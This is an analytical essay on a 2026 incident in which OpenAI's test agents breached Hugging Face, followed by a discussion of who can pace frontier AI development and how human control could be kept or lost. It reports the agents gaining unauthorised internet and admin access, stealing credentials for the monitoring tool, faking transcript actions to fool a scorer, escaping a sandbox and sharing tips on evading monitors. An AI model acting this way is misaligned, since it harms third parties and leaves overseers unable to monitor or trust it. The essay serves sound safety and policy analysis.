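| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file. | OpenAI, which had not noticed |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. | That team, and anyone it alerted |
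| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the store. An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop. | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known hole. | OpenAI's security team |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. | Whoever approved the restart |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. | OpenAI, which had not noticed |
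| 11 July | Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07 UTC. | Both companies |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30. METR could not establish why. | Both companies |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. | Hugging Face, which did so |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. | OpenAI, whose tests were still running |
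| 19 July | A security alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. | OpenAI, which did so |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then the public. | OpenAI |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. | OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its AI-assisted detection system connected several warning signs, and the company shut the agents out within two days of their first command on its servers. It also reported the intrusion to the police. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked them because the records contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off this kind of safeguard for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face's staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download.

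OpenAI began stopping its test runs eight days after the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had by then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI was responding to an alert set off by their activity there, not to the Hugging Face breach. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, they solved one of their assigned tasks.

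The main problem was not a slow alarm but that the people in charge didn't know enough to use their power to stop the agents well. The alarm worked on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the right test and let it continue. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI did interrupt its tests in early July, but it restarted them before the people in charge understood what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen the warning signs six weeks earlier.

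The smaller incident that OpenAI disclosed in September shows the same weakness. An agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI took 2.5 hours to end the run after a person had started reviewing it. By the response times that Pistillo and colleagues quote, at most 168 minutes passed between the agent's action and the end of the run. In the Hugging Face attack, agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one compromised server process to administrator access across several clusters of machines. A delay of nearly three hours would have given them a substantial part of that time.

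### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed some training of its frontier models. It is cutting the routes test agents could use to reach the internet, and it now requires risky code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. It has also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and tests. Before the breach, this monitoring focused on coding agents inside the company.

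The most useful change is probably that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the run. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and on clearer rules about who may stop or restart them. The rules on restarting matter just as much as the pause, because a pause achieves little if the next shift restarts the test with the same information.

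OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, because the company improved them using what it learned from this one. The next group of agents may do something that nobody has tuned a monitor to detect.

The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had faked some of the actions recorded in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, apparently as small tests of whether they could deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR read.

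METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. They could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out deception by these analysis agents. OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face agree on the broad outline, so it is still solid, but the finer claims about what the agents were trying to do deserve some caution.

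### Similar incidents

OpenAI's agents had already used an outside website without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that they made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating and on hiding from monitors. Fortune reported that this lasted roughly two months, but the dates in SiliconANGLE suggest about one month, from the first successful edit on 24 May to the last on 22 June. When a volunteer moderator noticed the agents and began deleting their pages, the agents created backups.

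OpenAI had filed the wiki case as a research matter, not a security incident. The same habit may explain why the people who handled the July outage never learned of the sighting in late May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying its disclosure practices "need to expand."

In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause.

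Other companies had incidents too. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's July disclosure of three real-world incidents during its hacking tests, a September news report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Meta's admission that its AI had hacked another company. These cases make it unlikely that the breach was due only to something specific to OpenAI. They don't show how common such behaviour is, because companies report only the incidents they find and choose to disclose.

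### How serious a loss of control it was

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation is an unwanted action with limited consequences. Bounded loss of control could cause great damage or significantly affect national security, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Strict loss of control cannot be contained.

The note that an agent left in May was a deviation, but the breach is harder to classify. Its known damage was modest: stolen credentials, some private data and code, and a great deal of repair work. But the definition of bounded loss of control depends on what could have happened, and the agents had administrator-level access at a company whose files many other developers use. Pistillo and colleagues count the 2026 incidents as bounded, which seems right for this one, though near the lower end. It was not a strict loss of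 control, since both companies regained control by ordinary means such as revoking credentials and shutting down machines. It would not count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition, because people had a clear way to end the breach once they knew about it.

### Escape or weak containment

One reading is that AI escaped human control. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed." Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications. This reading explains why repairing the package store didn't help for long. Unlike ordinary software with a badly configured network connection, the agents found new flaws, pooled their discoveries and continued even when they identified the attack as out of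 bounds in their own reasoning.

The other reading is that people gave capable agents a risky task and contained them poorly. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) draws attention to the controls around the test. OpenAI trained a model for persistence, gave it some tasks that were probably impossible, removed its filters and connected thousands of sandboxes to one shared service. OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. The tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The company has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but an effect that large would be hard to dismiss.

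Whether a sandbox is adequate depends on the model it has to contain, so one that works this year can fail the next. In an OpenAI account quoted by the blog thezvi, a model was instructed to post a result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post the result publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up.

Weak containment still explains more of the Hugging Face case. People at OpenAI had evidence of a problem or faced a decision in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July, before any agent had entered Hugging Face's servers. The escape reading explains why those mistakes had such large consequences, but it can obscure who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But the security expert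 Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. He added that the law is unclear, because hacking is a crime only if done knowingly.

Neither reading shows AI setting the direction of development. The agents chose their methods, their targets and many intermediate goals, but they were trying to pass a test that people had chosen. Before the breach, people decided which models OpenAI would build and what its research should aim for. Afterwards, they shelved the model and delayed other training.

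The incident does show how agents could influence development indirectly. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had rewarded such behaviour. Training thus made the agents' improvised habits part of the model, though nobody had chosen them. Agents could also affect decisions about safeguards by distorting test results. If the agents had fooled the scorer, OpenAI would have overestimated their hacking skills and probably become more cautious. It could become less cautious if agents used the same tricks on a test of good behaviour.

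## Who can slow or stop frontier development

A laboratory's leaders can still stop its work when they choose to. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shelved one model and delayed training others. Slowing the whole field is harder, because several companies, and probably more than one government, would have to act at about the same time. People in the industry call this "pacing the frontier." *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level.

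### Who has the power to stop

Chief executives can act fastest. They can halt a training run or hold back a release the same day, but only at their own company.

On paper, a board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The staff and Microsoft could force the board to reverse its decision because a laboratory is worth little without its researchers. Other arrangements give more weight to safety. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the company's directors. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 that its Safety and Security Committee could halt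 a release. Either power could still fail in practice, as the OpenAI board's did in 2023.

Investors can refuse to pay for the next data centre, but they can't easily stop a training run that has already started. They also usually want growth. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a $30 trillion market.

A cloud provider could stop a training run within minutes by switching off the machines it rents out, but a chip designer can only withhold chips it hasn't yet delivered. Either would lose a large customer. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, so cutting off its service would hurt their own investment. The US government already restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China to slow AI developers there.

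Governments have the strongest formal powers, since they can pass laws that bind every company in their territory. So far, the US government has mostly asked to examine models. According to PPC Land, an executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. Such a review gives officials useful notice of upcoming models but no power to block their release.

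### Companies turn to government, and government turns to companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, employees of the frontier laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." They wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories, and the software developer Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

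As Mowshowitz points out, the signatories asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. Some wanted more than this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it. Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

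People who run AI laboratories can slow their own companies, as Amodei could have done immediately at Anthropic. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so these leaders ask a government to slow development.

The pressure grew in September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, agreed with him in public and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, summarises its three steps:

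1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with rules that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

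Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and gave the evaluators the right to publish their findings without its editorial control. Altman replied in a post that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (quoted in full in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). According to Karpf, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, also responded favourably.

Rival chief executives rarely agree, but three of them did, and they found it easiest to agree on the step that demands least of their companies, which is to allow evaluators inside their laboratories. An evaluator can tell the public that a company is moving too fast, but can't make it slow down. Earlier that month, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing," not occasional decisions to slow down. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's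 website (2026), the signatories urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because they thought AI would probably advance faster than government could respond.

Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race. OpenAI similarly argues in its blueprint for a federal framework that democratic governments should decide the pace, rather than any single laboratory, company or interest group.

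### The White House Accord and a proposed ban

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. "Morally binding" means that no law penalises a company for breaking its word, although the accord leaves room for later legislation.

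Reuters reported the first deadlines in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

The accord has little to do with speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies had said that government should decide the pace, but the government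 left that decision to them. Audits could still help, because a board that has paid for a critical report will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problems. But no signatory promised to delay training a model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), an article in *Reason* magazine, objects in its title that the ban would reach systems already in use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. A ban would settle who has the authority to slow or stop development, since it would bind every company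 in the country, but the bill has not become law.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also slow a laboratory down by refusing to work, resigning, or telling outsiders what they know. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied this in a public letter on 8 October, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

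OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers give a different account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, says Korbak heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the letter describes him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests.

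OpenAI did not specify which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts could both be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company with dangerous technology needs to keep some secrets. The likely effect on other employees is easier to judge. The three wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." Evaluators working inside the company depend on staff to tell them where to look, and Altman had promised such evaluators access less than three weeks before the dismissals became public. If staff now expect to lose their jobs over a frank conversation, evaluators will learn less from that access.

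### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He wants the government to be able to block releases, and even internal training, that pose an unacceptable risk.

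Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the post, thinks the delay gets too much attention, because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

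Judged by the five questions, the delay is largely internal to Anthropic. The company's leaders set the goal, authorised the delay and can end it, and their staff do the work. Outsiders are involved only in checking, through the embedded evaluators who have begun working with the company.

The AI Futures Project estimates that starting a pretraining run six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate comes from the group's own model of how AI speeds up AI research. The simulated laboratory keeps doing research during the delay, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

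A rough calculation, simpler than the group's model, shows why the number is so small. Suppose that research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If the new model arrives *T* days late, the laboratory spends *T* days on research that would otherwise have taken *T*/*r* days, so it loses

*T*(1 − 1/*r*)

days. With *T* at 42 and *r* at 1.06, that is about 2.4 days. With *r* at 1.3, it is nearly 10. A loss of two to three days therefore corresponds to a new model that makes research only 5–8% faster than the old one, which seems low for a whole generation. The true effect could be several times larger and still be under two weeks.

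Lifland expects more from waiting periods, because they apply again to every new model. He reports estimates for two milestones: first, AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research, and second, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
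| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial," and for a frontier company it can be. He notes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delays by six weeks may lose much of its lead. Such a delay can set Anthropic back considerably and still matter little to the world, because Anthropic's loss depends on how close its next competitor is, while the benefit to the world depends on how much progress stops.

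The larger disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland expects safety to take many years and would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If no deal came, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

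Even Amodei's view seems to require China's cooperation. In September he wrote that a couple of years of pacing would give researchers time to reduce the risk, but he estimates that US models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year slowdown would erase that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. He proposes both, but the November essay concentrates on domestic law.

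### How a race can set the pace

All these people have some power to stop development, and nearly all say they would prefer a slower pace, yet the pace has barely changed. One explanation is that competition influences the field's direction more than any individual does. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalized this argument long before the current race began.

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity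 *e* ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose both choose the same safety level, and one of them considers cutting its own by a small amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, which is just *ε* here. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.8*s*, so it gains 0.8*sε*.
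- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it 0.5*ε*.

A team therefore gains from the cut as long as 0.8*s* is greater than 0.5. Two teams that start at complete safety will both keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.625, where the chance of disaster is 37.5%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected payoff, which comes to 0.6*s* in this example. Each team gets 0.6 if neither cuts safety and only 0.375 at the end of the race, but each could gain by being the first to cut.

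For any number of teams without information, safety settles at *μ*/(*en*), or at 1 if that is smaller. More teams make the outcome worse because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness. Information also makes it worse, as the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.8:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, three teams |
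|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 58% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 71% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 69% |

A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety, because that is its best chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is the lead divided by *e*, so if *e* is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. The present race looks most like the case where capability is public, since companies are a few months apart and publish benchmark scores. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but can reduce it if, for instance, capability matters much more than skimping and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

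The model is crude because it has one race, one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real laboratories release many AI systems and can learn from accidents that fall short of disaster. Its percentages come from assumed values of *μ* and *e* that nobody can measure. It does show that a race can be dangerous without reckless or malicious leaders.

Later models differ on whether fear of disaster is enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it isn't, however large the disaster. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect each side's choice between moving first and letting the other do so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk does rule out perpetual racing. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder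 to sustain. This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safer. Teams that race without an agreement may be more careful if they don't know how close their rivals are, while teams that have agreed to slow down need to know that nobody is cheating.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little experimental evidence. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a private risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the expected difference between the groups or an effect of participants' attitudes to risk. Early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind explained behaviour better. The result is suggestive at most, because the participants were playing a game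 rather than running companies, and the risk fell only on the person who took it. It is consistent with the complaint that laboratories pay more attention to each other than to the danger.

### Agreements that slowed earlier races

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the rational choice. The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that this overstates the benefits of winning and leaves out much of the risk, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the paper is right, slowing down could serve a country's own interest even without a treaty.

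Governments and scientists have also restrained races by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, such agreements can move teams away from the outcome competition would produce, and building trust lowers *e*. In the two-team example without information, lowering *e* from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

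The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent for limiting AI research. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. Missiles were easier to control, largely because inspectors could count them. A promise to do less AI research looks more like the ban on biological weapons, since an outsider can't tell what a data centre is doing by looking at the building.

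But frontier research does need enormous numbers of chips, and people can count those. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to use this. A company would move computing power away from making models more capable and towards other uses, such as serving customers, and would prove it in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, when, on which model and with what data.
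2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else, using both AI and people. Work that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

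In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 66% of the computing power, including customer use that feeds back into training. In the slowed version, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Slowing down this way would be much cheaper than leaving the chips idle because the company would still have products to sell. If labour and computing power matter equally to discovery, as in Cotra's calculation of how far AI has sped up research, the cut from 66% to 20% would by itself reduce the rate of discovery to about 55% of its previous level. The real slowdown would probably be greater because AI agents that do research also run on these chips.

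This approach has one clear advantage over Amodei's idea of blocking models that are too capable for their safeguards. Amodei's idea requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland expects every such judgement to be contested. Counting chip-hours also requires judgement, because the line between capabilities work and other research is blurred, but misclassifying one project changes the total only slightly.

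Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. They also want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has legal consequences, such as in financial disclosures, so that chief executives and boards have a reason to check the numbers themselves.

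Two loopholes of particular concern are capabilities work given a harmless label and research on unlogged computers. A laboratory could, for example, pay another firm to run its experiments. The laboratory's own records would not reveal this, so auditors would also need records from the cloud providers and chip sellers that supply the rest of the industry.

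## Three accounts of where control is heading

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on what would happen to human control without one. Three arguments from 2025 differ on this. The first is that people will probably stay in control, the second is that they will probably lose it gradually without anybody seizing it, and the third is that a handful of people could use AI to take it from everyone else. The main disagreement is about what keeps ordinary people in charge today.

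### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the optimistic case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word, because their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. Their argument has four steps:

1. Capability is different from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but an AI system gains power only if people give it access to things that matter.
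2. People grant such access slowly where mistakes are costly, because they want evidence that the system works and regulators often demand it.
3. Slow deployment leaves time to build controls such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Organisations have a reason to build them, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.
4. People can therefore stay in control without first solving alignment, and most of the work of safety falls to the institutions that use AI.

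There is decent evidence that deployment is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan added that the accuracy of AI agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

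AI development is a counterexample. It is also a high-stakes setting, yet AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in little more than a year. Narayanan replies that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. People still decide what to build and are responsible for the result.

The claim about incentives fits some industries better than others. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, leads its market, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of this difference. But they admit that social media turned out differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a news feed than a crash to a car. The incentive to be safe is weaker still for a government department, because its mistakes can be hard to trace and no competitor will take its customers.

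The blogger theahura (2026) raises a more basic objection in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, it could also replace the people who specify and oversee the work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI alone will do much better than people who use AI, at least outside a few areas such as chess. In his talk, Narayanan also calls a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian," whether or not the AI is aligned, and says that preventing it will take policy and politics.

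That is a good reason to want people to stay in charge, but it makes human control a goal rather than a prediction. If AI managers outperformed human ones, the market forces that are supposed to preserve human control would favour removing the humans.

Slow deployment also protects people from accidents better than from misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the job market slowly, but thinks its unforeseen abilities could still justify banning some products. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They would rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, hospitals and power companies would use AI to find their own security flaws, and firms that sell synthetic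 DNA would screen their orders better. They argue that restricting models would delay attackers only briefly, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best.

### What 2026 did to the argument

The Hugging Face breach is awkward for the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would face "immediate shutdown and redesign" if it took the order so literally that it tried to steal them. But OpenAI was still running its tests weeks after its staff first saw agents break the rules. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also places AI's risks in deployment rather than development, but most of the agents in the breach ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

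One could reply that a test with a path to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that the breach shows why ordinary controls matter, such as giving a system only the access it needs. This seems a fair account of what went wrong. But if testing inside a laboratory counts as deployment, then deployment is fast in one very high-stakes setting.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observe that the safety community has mostly treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Besides the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, they mention one in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

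Two months later they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that alignment is only one of many defences and that resilience, the most neglected, must become central. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do. But the 2025 essay said that staying in control required no drastic policy interventions, whereas the new text says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change." The two statements are compatible, because adapting to AI is a larger task than controlling it, but the second is noticeably less relaxed.

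Narayanan says the argument holds unless there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He doubts that even this would transform the economy quickly, because many obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new drug would still need clinical trials, for example. He and his colleagues are testing how close AI is to doing research on its own, and expert reviewers rejected the first papers their agents produced.

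He was less convincing when he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents counts against this, although he did expect AI to do best where a computer can check the answer.

His most useful example of who sets the direction of AI development is peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. He argues that if the field automates it, AI systems will decide which work counts as progress, and people will have given up control over where the field goes. They would do so to save time, without any AI having to disobey them.

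### Gradual disempowerment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to keep AI under control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) asks what keeps those institutions working for people. The answer is partly elections and consumer choice, and partly that institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. If a government treats its people badly enough, they will stop working, stop paying taxes or stop obeying.

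AI could take over many of these roles. Each company or ministry that replaces people may have a sensible reason, such as lower costs or the fear of losing to a competitor that has already done it. But as institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them. Votes and boycotts also weaken, because they work partly by threatening to withdraw something the other side needs. All of this could happen without an AI rebelling or even misunderstanding an instruction. Kulveit and colleagues think it could follow from current trends and incentives, without a single transformative advance in AI.

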